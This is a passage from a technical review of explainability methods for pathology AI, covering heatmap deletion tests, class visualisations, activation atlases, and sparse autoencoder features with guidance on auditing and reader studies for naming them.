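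$$\mathrm{SRG} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f\big(X_m^{\text{lowest first}}\big) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100} f\big(X_m^{\text{highest first}}\big)$$

Symmetric relevance gain (SRG) scores a map by removing tissue in the order of importance the map assigns. If the predicted probability of cancer averages 0.8 when the unimportant tissue is removed first and 0.3 when the important tissue is removed first, the SRG is the difference, 0.5. A random map scores about zero because the order of removal makes no difference. The task model accepts any number of patches, so tissue can be removed without covering it with a black square.

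Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used the test to compare six kinds of map in 60 settings, which combined ten datasets, two encoders (UNI2-h and Virchow2) and three designs of task model. For each slide, they ranked the six maps along with a random one. The best method, which they call "Single", gives the task model one patch at a time and records the output. Its average rank was 1.8, compared with 2.1 for LRP and 2.8 for Integrated Gradients. Attention and two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and attention maps were often no better than random ones.

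"Single" ranked first for task models that pool by attention, even though it discards the attention weights. It treats each patch as a whole slide, so every patch receives a weight of 1. Its ranking suggests that the model's output for each patch matters more to the prediction than the weights do. For transformer task models, in which patches exchange information before the model pools them, LRP was consistently best. Attention came closer to the best methods in classification tasks than in predicting survival or a continuous measurement.

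A map that passes the deletion test shows what the model relies on, but that could still be a pen mark. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues compared some maps with an independent measurement, spatial transcriptomics, which records gene activity at many points across a tissue section. They trained models to predict the total activity of a gene in a region of breast cancer tissue and checked whether the maps matched the measured activity patch by patch. For the gene FASN, the three better methods reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 on three of four slides. For ERBB2, correlations ranged from about 0.15 on the worst slide to 0.64 on the best. Attention maps did worse for both genes. Four slides are very few, but this kind of comparison could show an auditor whether a molecular prediction is based on the tissue where the molecule is found.

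*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, also describes the reverse test, called insertion, which starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked areas first. If the map is good, the model's confidence should rise quickly.

### How much the methods disagree

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Eduardo Costa da Silva, 2026) compared pixel-level maps for three convolutional networks (an older type of image network) that detect breast cancer metastases in small patches. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient, and Grad-CAM++ refines those weights pixel by pixel. LIME hides random parts of the image thousands of times and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide credit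 for the prediction among parts of the image.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists' outlines (1 = identical) | Average fall in predicted probability as top pixels are removed | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged over three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME on square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
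| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The overlap figures are for the most accurate of the three networks, and the deletion figures are averages over all three.

Grad-CAM++ produced the maps that best matched the pathologists, but SHAP did better on the deletion test, which checks how well a map describes the model. The deletion test should count for more in an audit, because a map that always outlined the tumour would look right to pathologists even if the model were using something else.

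The methods also produced different maps. The Dice coefficient, which measures overlap, ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 between pairs of maps. At 0.52, two highlighted regions share about 35 per cent of the total area they cover, and at 0.71 they share about 55 per cent. These figures come from testing the three networks on a single benchmark.

Da Silva proposes treating regions that at least two of the three most similar methods highlight as high-confidence evidence. This is a reasonable way to choose where to look, but methods that share a bias will highlight the same wrong region, so the auditor still has to delete the region and check how the model's output changes. The best method also depends on the model. LIME and "Single" both work by changing the input, yet LIME trailed Grad-CAM++ here, while "Single" led the comparison by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues. Running the deletion test on the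 model under audit is safer than adopting the method that won a published comparison.

Computing time also limits the choice. At the speeds in the table, mapping all 10,000 patches of a slide takes ten minutes with Grad-CAM++ and about 39 hours with SHAP.

### The right place, but an uncertain reason

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes some head and neck cancers. These cancers tend to have many lymphocytes and small tumour cells with dark nuclei, but the diagnosis relies on special stains or molecular tests. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained a task model on Virchow2 embeddings to predict HPV from ordinary H&E slides, with an AUROC of 0.90. They used LRP, the most faithful method for this design, to find the 10% of each slide that most supported a positive prediction, and counted the cells of each type there.

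The HPV-positive slides fell into several groups. In one group, inflammatory cells inside the tumour made up 44 per cent of the cells in the highlighted areas. A pathologist confirmed dense lymphocyte infiltration, a known sign of HPV.

In another group, the highlights contained many inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related cancers often arise in the tonsil, which is full of lymphocytes even in healthy people. The model might have been responding to an immune reaction to the tumour, or it might have recognised the tonsil and predicted HPV from the tumour's location. A better heatmap would not show which, because both strategies would highlight the same cells. An auditor could start by checking the model's predictions for HPV-negative tonsil tumours, where the second strategy would fail.

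In a further group, which was harder to explain, the highlights were mostly tumour cells. In five HPV-positive slides, the pathologist found none of the usual signs of HPV. These tumours had few or no lymphocytes and showed keratinisation, which is more typical of HPV-negative disease. The model may be responding to a pattern that pathologists don't know, or to an artefact present throughout the tumour tissue.

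*CPathOGen* (2026) uses counterfactual images, which change one property of the tissue, to separate such explanations. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) points out that heatmaps also don't explain how a model combines evidence from different regions. If a model predicts HPV only when lymphocytes and a certain kind of tumour cell are both present, a heatmap will highlight both but won't show that the prediction requires them together.

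### Images synthesised from the model

A class visualisation is an image that a program generates to make one of the model's scores, such as its score for lymphocytes, as high as possible. The program starts with random noise and leaves the model unchanged. It calculates how each part of the image would have to change to raise the score, adjusts the image slightly, and repeats this thousands of times. The result does not depict any patient. If the model has learned to recognise lymphocytes by their small, dark, crowded nuclei, the image should fill up with something similar.

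An activation atlas gives an overview of many patterns. A program runs a large set of real patches through the encoder and records the numbers each patch produces at a chosen layer. A method called t-SNE then arranges the patches on a flat map so that those with similar numbers lie close together. The program lays a grid over the map, averages the numbers within each square, and synthesises an image that produces the same average in the encoder. The atlas is a sheet of these small images, which change gradually from one kind of tissue to another.

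t-SNE preserves close neighbourhoods but distorts the distances between them, so a wide gap between two groups of pictures on this sheet doesn't prove that the encoder separates them well.

### What four pathologists recognised

In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether pathologists can read such images. They trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen copy of UNI for two kinds of task. One was to sort patches of colorectal tissue into nine types, including fat, muscle, lymphocytes and tumour. The other was to identify the type of cancer in a patch from a set of five, eight or eleven cancers. The classifier was 92 per cent accurate on the tissue types and 86 per cent accurate on the eleven cancers.

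In the preprint *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists, one of them board-certified, independently labelled real patches, class visualisations and atlas pictures, and could mark any image as uncertain. The agreement figures below, from the same preprint, measure how well the pathologists agreed with one another.

| Images | Classes | Agreement (Fleiss' κ) |
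|---|---|---|
| Real patches | Nine tissue types | 0.75 |
| Class visualisations | Nine tissue types | 0.31 |
| Activation atlas | Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Activation atlas | Five cancers, similar adenocarcinomas merged | 0.82 |
| Activation atlas | Five cancers, all separate | 0.59 |
| Activation atlas | Eight cancers, similar adenocarcinomas merged | 0.30 |
| Activation atlas | Eleven cancers, similar adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
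| Activation atlas | Eleven cancers, all separate | 0.11 |

The pathologists could often recognise fat, lymphocytes, normal mucosa and tumour in the class visualisations, but they confused muscle with the fibrous tissue around tumours, which is also pink and full of spindle-shaped cells. Gustav and colleagues made 42 comparisons between real patches and class visualisations, across different tasks and measures, and the real patches did better in all of them.

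Agreement fell as the cancers became more alike. The set of five contains sarcoma, lymphoma, melanoma, colon cancer and rectal cancer. Merging the last two, which look much the same under a microscope, raised agreement from 0.59 to 0.82. Similarity seems to matter more than the number of classes, because agreement was slightly higher for the eleven merged cancers than for the eight. The 0.11 for eleven separate cancers is less certain than it looks, because Fleiss' κ leaves out pictures that any pathologist marked as uncertain. Krippendorff's α, a related measure that keeps them, was 0.24.

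The preprint concluded that the ambiguity reflected real pathological complexity "rather than visualization artifacts". The published article more cautiously says that the two vary together, which is all the evidence supports. On the nine tissue types, agreement dropped from 0.75 to 0.31 when the pathologists moved from real patches to synthetic ones, although the classifier could tell these tissues apart very well. The synthesis must therefore lose or distort a good deal. When pathologists can't name a class visualisation, the model may be using an unfamiliar pattern, or the picture may be poor.

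Class visualisations are particularly poor at showing whether a model relies on colour. Their colours do not correspond to H&E staining, so Gustav and colleagues advise reading mainly the texture, cell density and arrangement. They suggest that experts could use the images to spot staining differences and other shortcuts, but if a model recognised a cancer by one hospital's shade of pink, its image might look no stranger than the rest. They did not normalise the colours of the cancer patches, so their own classifier could have learned such a shortcut. Researchers could test whether pathologists can detect one by planting a known stain difference in the training data, much as Hägele and colleagues planted their square.

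The atlases also show an intermediate layer of the encoder. Gustav and colleagues inspected all 24 layers and chose the 14th because its pictures were neither too simple nor too fragmented. The classifier uses the output of the last layer, so a pattern that is clear in the atlas may have changed by the time it affects a prediction.

### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | Access needed | Typical error |
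|---|---|---|---|
| Which patches did the task model weight most? | Attention map | Attention weights and patch locations | Treating a bright patch as evidence for the diagnosis |
| Which patches raised or lowered the prediction? | LRP or Integrated Gradients on patches | Task model and stored embeddings | Overlooking evidence that counts only in combination |
| What would the model predict from this patch alone? | "Single" | Ability to run the task model on chosen patches | Ignoring the influence of surrounding tissue |
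| Which details within a patch mattered? | LRP or Integrated Gradients on pixels | Weights of encoder and task model | Mistaking an effect of the reference image for one of the tissue |
| Does this heatmap describe the model? | Deletion test | Ability to rerun the model with tissue removed | Taking a pass as proof that the evidence is medically sound |
| What does one output respond to in general? | Class visualisation | Weights of encoder and task model | Reading artefacts of the synthesis as morphology |
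| Which patterns does the encoder group together? | Activation atlas | Encoder weights and a large set of patches | Reading distances on the map as differences in the encoder |

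## Splitting an embedding into separate features

A heatmap shows an auditor where the evidence lies in the tissue, but several properties of that tissue could explain the result. Pathologists also often struggled to name what they saw in images synthesised from a model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a large learned dictionary. If the method works well, each feature corresponds to one pattern in the tissue, and the auditor can look up the patches where that feature is strongest.

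### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the embedding of one patch, with $d$ numbers, and let the dictionary hold $m$ features, usually many more than $d$. The autoencoder has an encoder of its own, which is just a matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ and a list of offsets $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$. It gives every feature a score, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

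$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The scores that remain are the activations. The decoder then tries to rebuild the embedding from them. It multiplies each activation $f_j$ by the direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ of its feature, adds up the results and adds a constant offset:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

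Only $k$ terms of this sum differ from zero. Training adjusts all the weights to make the rebuilt embeddings as close as possible to the originals, averaged over $N$ patches:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \hat{\mathbf{h}}_i \right\rVert^2$$

The training data contain no labels for lymphocytes, glands or any other structure. Without the limit on $k$, the autoencoder could copy every embedding perfectly, and its features would mean no more than the original numbers. Because only $k$ directions are available per patch, a good way to lower the error is to reserve a direction for each pattern that recurs across many patches. Training only tends to produce such features, and the loss contains no term that rewards a feature for making sense to a pathologist.

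*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the main other ways to keep the sum short. An older design has no fixed $k$ and adds a penalty on the total activation to the loss, which removes weak activations but also shrinks the strong ones. A strict $k$ avoids the shrinkage but forces every patch to use the same number of features, although a patch of plain fat has less in it than a patch of inflamed tumour. BatchTopK ranks the activations of a whole batch of patches together, so a complicated patch can use more features than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, because otherwise a patch's features would depend on which other patches were in the batch.

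### A worked example

Suppose a patch has the embedding (1.3, 1.5, 0.5), the dictionary has five features, and $k = 2$. The names in the table are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder and decoder use the same directions, and the offsets are left out.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphocytes | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Mucin | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.42 | 0 |
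| Connective tissue | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.30 | 0 |
| Dark stain | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pale stain | (0, 0, −1) | −0.50 | 0 |

Each score is the sum of the embedding's numbers multiplied by the matching numbers in the direction. For lymphocytes, this gives 1.3 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.98. Only the two highest scores are kept, and the decoder uses them to compute 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.50 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.188, 1.584, 0.5). The squared error is about 0.02, or 0.5% of the embedding's squared length. The embedding's three unnamed numbers can now be read as a high score for lymphocytes and a lower one for dark stain.

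A second patch contains three patterns: lymphocytes with strength 2, mucin with strength 1 and dark stain with strength 0.5. Its embedding is (1.8, 0.8, 0.5). Lymphocytes score 1.72, dark stain 0.50 and mucin only 0.44, because the lymphocyte direction points partly away from the mucin direction, which lowers the mucin score. The autoencoder therefore drops mucin, although the patch has twice as much of it as of dark stain. The rebuilt embedding is (1.032, 1.376, 0.5), and the error is 22 per cent of the squared length. If the encoder had kept mucin instead of dark stain, the right activations would have reduced the error to 6 per cent. An encoder with separately trained weights can correct some of this overlap, but it must still leave out one of the three patterns.

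### First results on tissue

The method came to pathology from language models. In *Interpretability Analysis on a Pathology Foundation Model Reveals Biologically Relevant Embeddings* (2024), Le et al. analysed a small vision transformer from PathAI, a company that develops AI for pathology. They called their work preliminary and the first of its kind in medical imaging. Using one set of pathology images and a second set paired with spatial transcriptomics, they found that the embedding space represented cell and tissue morphology and gene expression in an interpretable way. According to Zafeiriou and colleagues' summary of the study, some of the sparse features were associated with technical variation.

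PathAI's 2025 follow-up, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, examined how useful such features are. Single features correlated strongly with the counts of particular cell types, such as plasma cells and lymphocytes. The researchers found nothing similar in an encoder trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that these representations came from the pathology training rather than the autoencoder. The features also generalised to a dataset from outside the original domain. Cell counts are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone's impression of an image, though a feature for dark, crowded nuclei in general would also correlate with lymphocyte counts. The study concludes that the features are still not completely monosemantic.

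Other groups have since trained their own dictionaries. Zhao, Maliga and colleagues (2026) released one for UNI in *Compositional and interpretable representation of histology using AI foundation models*, with a demonstration program that maps several features on new slides. It works on any H&E slides that the user cuts into patches of about 120 micrometres and embeds with UNI.

### Three dictionaries compared

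Settings vary widely across three recent dictionaries. The *Histoscope* tool uses one for colorectal tissue. That dictionary's download page, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, lists its settings. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, a June 2026 preprint by Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, presents PICASSO, a dictionary for many kinds of cancer. The third is part of Zafeiriou and colleagues' prostate grading system.

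| | Histoscope | PICASSO | Gleason system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology encoder | UNI | Virchow2 | UNI2-h, 18th of 24 blocks |
| Input | Whole patch | Whole patch, 128 µm wide | Square of tissue, 32 µm wide |
| Numbers per input | 1,024 | 1,280 | 1,536 |
| Features in the dictionary | 49,152 | 40,960 | 2,048 |
| Active features per input | 250 | 30 | 48 on average |
| Training tissue | Colorectal | 32 cancer types | Prostate biopsies |
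| Left unexplained | About 13% (estimate) | Under 20% | 17% |

The last row gives the share of the variation in the embeddings that the reconstruction misses. The Histoscope figure is an estimate because mnhcorp gives only a raw loss of 0.00013. The preprocessing scales each embedding to length 1, so if the loss is the usual average over all 1,024 numbers, the error is about 13 per cent of the squared length. Histoscope uses 250 features for each patch, about one for every four numbers in UNI's embedding, so its lower error doesn't make it the better dictionary.

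#### How many features to keep active

A small $k$ gives a description short enough for a person to read, but it leaves out more of the embedding. Kim and colleagues trained dictionaries with $k$ set to 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100, and chose 30 as the lowest value that explained more than 80 per cent of the variance. That threshold is a convention, and there is no known biological reason to think the remaining variance matters less.

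In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on CT and MRI images. They trained 32 configurations for each of two encoders and ranked them by how well the features supported anatomical classification and by how consistently a feature's top ten images showed the same organs. For BiomedParse, an encoder for biomedical images, one of the sparser settings ranked first for consistency but twelfth for classification. They preferred a dictionary with twice the $k$, which ranked second and third on these measures. An auditor could run the same kind of comparison on a pathology model, but organ labels are a much coarser standard than tissue patterns.

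#### How large to make the dictionary

Adding features to a dictionary reduces its reconstruction error, with diminishing returns. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the language model GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. The first doubling cut the error by 18 per cent and the last by 6 per cent.

Somebody also has to look at the features, which at one minute each would take a pathologist about 34 hours for the Gleason dictionary and 85 working days for PICASSO. The task is smaller in practice because only around 10,000 of PICASSO's features are active in more than 0.1 per cent of patches. But the training set had over 120 million patches, so even a rarer feature can occur in tens of thousands of them, and some of these features may well represent rare tumours. Others may never activate, which wastes capacity, so some training recipes include an extra loss that keeps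 features from becoming permanently inactive.

#### What to feed into it

Most task models take a whole-patch embedding as input, so a dictionary for that embedding describes the information those models receive. It can't show where in the patch a pattern lies. The Gleason system instead uses the encoder's output for 16 smaller squares per patch, each with room for perhaps six tightly packed cells. This produces much finer maps but requires 16 times as many inputs. Because the output for each square also reflects its surroundings, a feature may be active in a square whose own cells don't show the pattern.

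The layer on which a dictionary is trained also matters. PathAI's 2025 study found that the encoder became robust to scanner type only towards its later layers, so a dictionary trained on an early layer could contain scanner features that have largely disappeared from the embedding a task model uses. Even small differences in the input prevent a dictionary from being reused. PICASSO's dictionary requires the 1,280-number version of Virchow2's output and does not work with the 2,560-number version, and Histoscope's requires embeddings normalised with the statistics of its own training set.

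#### Which tissue to train on

A dictionary can only learn features for patterns that occur in its training tissue. PICASSO's 11,603 slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumours, so its dictionary may lack good features for the dysplasia and inflammation in a Barrett's biopsy.

A dictionary can still work fairly well on tissue from new sources. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained theirs on biopsies from one Dutch source and tuned it on tissue cores. The dictionary's median error was 21 per cent on held-out biopsies from the original source, 25 per cent on patches from an outside hospital, and 25 to 27 per cent on a further cohort scanned on three machines. The number of active features stayed close to 48 throughout.

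An auditor could not have used the reconstruction error to flag unfamiliar slides here. The error was slightly lower on the Hamamatsu scans (25 per cent) than on the Leica scans (26 per cent), although the system's grades agreed much less well with the pathologists' on the Hamamatsu scans.

#### What it costs

Training a dictionary takes little computing power by the standards of the field. Kim and colleagues trained a PICASSO dictionary in 14 hours and 10 minutes on a single graphics processor, using embeddings of about 123 million patches. That time doesn't include computing the embeddings, but a hospital that already stores them could feasibly train a dictionary on its own slides.

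### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary that misses 17 per cent of the variation might miss what a task model relies on. Kim and colleagues tested this by feeding rebuilt embeddings to several task models and comparing the predictions with those from the original embeddings. The mean Kullback–Leibler divergence over 100,000 samples was below 0.01. For comparison, a prediction that moves from 50 to 57 per cent has a divergence of about 0.01. The average change was therefore small, but a few predictions could still have changed a lot.

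They also report that PICASSO explained more variance than two older methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, at every number of components. The comparison with principal component analysis slightly favors PICASSO, because principal component analysis describes every patch with the same 30 directions, while PICASSO uses a separate selection of 30 from 40,960 for each patch.

A dictionary's average error is a poor guide to what it misses, because the error is concentrated on inputs with patterns the dictionary lacks. In the study by Leask and colleagues, the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 did not. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 on text where the larger dictionary's "make sure" feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. In pathology, a pattern found in one patch in 10,000 adds almost nothing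 to the average error, so a dictionary can miss the pattern and still have a low average error.

For a task model that computes a weighted sum, an auditor can calculate exactly how much of a patch's score the features fail to explain. If $\mathbf{c}$ holds the task model's weights and $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the residual, then

$$\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j} f_j\,\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$$

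A task model for detecting mucin, with weights (0.6, −0.8, 0), gives the second patch from the worked example a score of +0.44. The two active features contribute −0.48, and the residual contributes +0.92. Someone who looked only at the features would conclude that this patch counted against mucin, when the model was responding to the mucin that the dictionary had dropped. An audit that reports features should also report the size of the residual's contribution.

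The Gleason system avoids the problem because its grading network reads only the feature activations, so nothing in the residual can affect a grade. To test how this affects performance, Zafeiriou and colleagues trained two networks the same way, one on the features and one on the original embedding. On slides from the original source, the network trained on features outlined tissue classes slightly less accurately (average Dice overlap of 0.728 against 0.742), but its slide-level grades agreed better with the reference (κ of 0.803 against 0.762). On the outside hospital's slides, it did better for patterns 4 and 5. This may be because the residual contains details of the training hospital that do not apply elsewhere, though the outside test set had only 21 patients.

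A low error doesn't prove that the features mean anything either, because it only shows that the dictionary copies the embedding well, whatever the embedding contains. Wesp and colleagues also trained dictionaries on an encoder with random weights, which had learned nothing. The best of these dictionaries reconstructed 91.5 per cent of the variance. Yet features from the random encoder reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65 in classifying anatomy, compared with about 0.91 for the embeddings of the two trained encoders.

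### Features that split and merge

Dictionaries are harder to audit because the patterns they list depend on their size. Leask and colleagues found that a larger dictionary can add new patterns as well as detail. They compared dictionaries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two features that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in the dictionary half its size. Most features below this threshold improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction when added to it, which means they held information that it had missed altogether.

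Many of the remaining features had split. A broad feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrow ones in a large one. For example, a feature for base64 text can split into features for its letters, its digits and encoded ordinary text. In tissue, "lymphocytes" might split into sparse lymphocytes, dense sheets of lymphocytes and lymphocytes beside tumour. The Gleason system used 24 features for cribriform glands even in a dictionary of 2,048, so an auditor who removed only one of them would have badly underestimated how much the grade depends on the pattern.

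Merging is harder to notice. Leask and colleagues explain it with shapes that come in three colours and three forms. Six features, one for each colour and one for each form, can describe every shape, but each shape activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so each shape activates only one. The limit on active features favours these combined features, even though they contain no new information.

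To test how common merging is, the researchers trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It approximated each direction by combining about four of its own 2,304 features, and these approximations accounted for 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, was split into science, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the correct original feature out of five in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

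Merged features are a concern for an audit when they combine a tissue pattern with a technical one. Instead of separate features for glands and stain, a large dictionary might contain "cribriform glands in a pale stain" and "cribriform glands in a dark stain". Pathologists would correctly label both features cribriform, and nobody would notice that the model handles the glands differently depending on the stain.

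Matryoshka autoencoders partly address this problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the embedding without the rest, so that broad patterns keep their own features. In the Gleason system, the first 512 features, the first 1,024 and all 2,048 must each reconstruct the embedding. Wesp and colleagues used four such levels, and for BiomedParse the median feature was active in roughly 40,000 images at the broadest level and 1,200 at the finest. This orders the features from general to specific, but users must still choose the dictionary's size. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

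### A different dictionary from each training run

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed, keeping even the order of the data the same. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, maximising the total similarity, and counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features for the small language model Pythia 160M (about 32,000 features per dictionary) and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B (131,000 features). Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features had appeared in no other run.

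Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared features were also clearly interpretable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another run responded to stray characters inside words. So if an auditor finds no feature for mitoses, for example, the encoder may still represent them, and another training run might have produced a feature for them.

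Features learned from image encoders also change between training runs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries four times on each of several vision models. For the general-purpose version of DINOv2, whose training method UNI and Virchow2 borrow, the average similarity between paired features from different runs was about 0.5. Fel and colleagues interpret this to mean that roughly half the features recur and half are new. Many features each shifting somewhat could produce the same average, which would be less serious.

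Paulo and Belrose found that features overlapped less between seeds with larger dictionaries and higher $k$, and more with longer training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with the largest amount of training data, about 64 per cent of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56 per cent at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$. If tissue embeddings behave similarly, Histoscope's dictionary, with 49,152 features, $k = 250$ and a single published seed, has the highest risk of unstable features of the three, and the Gleason dictionary has the lowest.

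More training data help, but a low reconstruction error doesn't mean there are enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared small training sets with a reference run on 500 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but for one dictionary only 2 per cent of features closely matched those of the reference run, compared with 29 per cent with 50 million tokens.

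Ghosh and colleagues summarise later research that makes this instability less of a concern for an audit. It found that the unstable features carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and that as a group they cover regions of the embedding space that recur from run to run. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same region with different axes, so a claim about a group of related features is safer than a claim about a single feature. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested groups for this reason, and most of their maps were stable across independently trained dictionaries.

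Stability is also a useful check on explanations that merely sound right. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with those for a copy with random weights. Automatically written descriptions of features could score well even for the random copy, which had learned nothing. The share of features that recurred across seeds was large for the real model but dropped sharply for the random copy.

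Pathologists can guard against unstable features by training several dictionaries and relying on the features that recur. Five runs of PICASSO would take about three days on one graphics processor. If several runs are not possible, statistics from a single run can help identify unstable features. In the *Neighbor Crowding* study, six such statistics together predicted feature stability with an AUROC of 0.87.

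Fel and colleagues change the autoencoder itself. They require each direction to be a weighted average of real embeddings:

$$\mathbf{d}_j = \sum_{i} w_{ji}\,\mathbf{h}_i, \qquad w_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_{ji} = 1$$

Restricting directions to parts of the space where images lie made the dictionaries about as stable as those from older methods. A slightly relaxed version of this restriction matched ordinary sparse autoencoders in reconstruction. The tests used everyday images, so a pathology group would have to repeat the comparison on tissue.

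## Naming the features and checking the names

A sparse autoencoder's features are only numbered, so a pathologist has to name them by looking at the tissue that activates each one most strongly. If the pathologist sees lymphocytes there, they might name the feature "lymphocytes". This name is a hypothesis, because the feature may respond to any small, dark nucleus, or to both lymphocytes and something unrelated that the pathologist never saw. A wrong name can lead to false findings later in the audit, such as that a model "relies on lymphocytes".

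Auditors can check names with a reader study, in which several pathologists judge the same images independently, under rules fixed beforehand.

### Choosing what the readers see

A panel normally shows the patches with the highest activation, perhaps 16. Neighbouring patches from one slide resemble each other whatever the feature responds to, so it is best to take only one patch per patient. The patches should also come from slides that were not used to train the dictionary. Kim and colleagues did this for PICASSO.

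The top patches can mislead because they show a feature only at its clearest. If a PICASSO feature is active in 120,000 patches, a panel of the top 16 shows one in 7,500 of them. The feature might respond at full strength to dense lymphocytes and at half strength to any crowded dark nuclei, including those of a small-cell tumour. A task model receives the weak activations too. The auditor should split the active patches into bands by activation strength, draw some at random from each band, and check whether the name still fits. It also helps to look for patches that contain the named pattern but don't activate the feature. If a "mucin" feature is inactive in half of all mucinous patches, the name is too broad.

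Control panels show how often pathologists find a common pattern where none exists. Patches drawn at random from the whole collection make an easy control, because a mix of fat, muscle and tumour obviously has no common pattern. A harder control uses the patches that score highest along a random direction in the embedding space, which will often look alike because nearby embeddings tend to come from similar tissue. If pathologists see one pattern in 80 per cent of feature panels and in 60 per cent of random-direction panels, the dictionary has improved on random directions by only 20 percentage points.

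The choice of features matters as much as the choice of patches. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues trained a dictionary of 49,152 features on images of single blood cells. They sorted the strongly activating features into ten clusters, drew five from each, and showed all 50 to a specialist with about 15 years of experience. Drawing from every cluster avoids picking 50 versions of the same pattern. But only about 2,900 features passed their threshold for strong activation, so the sample is weak evidence about the other 94 per cent. With only one reader, they also could not measure agreement between readers.

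An auditor needs a random sample of about 96 features to estimate a share near 80 per cent to within 8 percentage points either way, because 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 96) is 0.08. Adding 48 control panels brings the total to 144, which would take each reader a little over seven hours at three minutes per panel.

### Collecting names and measuring agreement

Readers should not know which panels are controls, which diagnoses the patches carry, or what anyone else has called the feature. For each panel, they first say whether most patches share one pattern, then describe it in their own words and count the patches that show it. They see a list of candidate names only after that.

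Whether pathologists name a feature before or after seeing suggested names matters, because a suggestion can change their answer. *iSight* (2026), which presents an AI system for reading protein stains, used a two-step design that suits feature naming. Eight pathologists labelled each image, saw the model's label, and could then revise their own. The study counted how often a pathologist who had disagreed with the model switched to its answer. In a naming study, the same count would show how many pathologists wrote "crowded dark nuclei" and changed it to "lymphocytes" after seeing that word in a list of suggestions.

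Free-text descriptions need sorting before anyone can compare them. Someone who doesn't know which feature each description belongs to should decide whether "lymphoid aggregate" and "dense lymphocytes" count as the same name. It helps to score agreement twice, once on the specific term and once on a broader category such as inflammation.

The simplest measure is mean pairwise agreement, which *iSight* also used. Eight readers form 28 pairs. If six write "lymphocytes" and two write "plasma cells", 15 pairs agree on the first name and one pair on the second, which gives 16/28, or 0.57.

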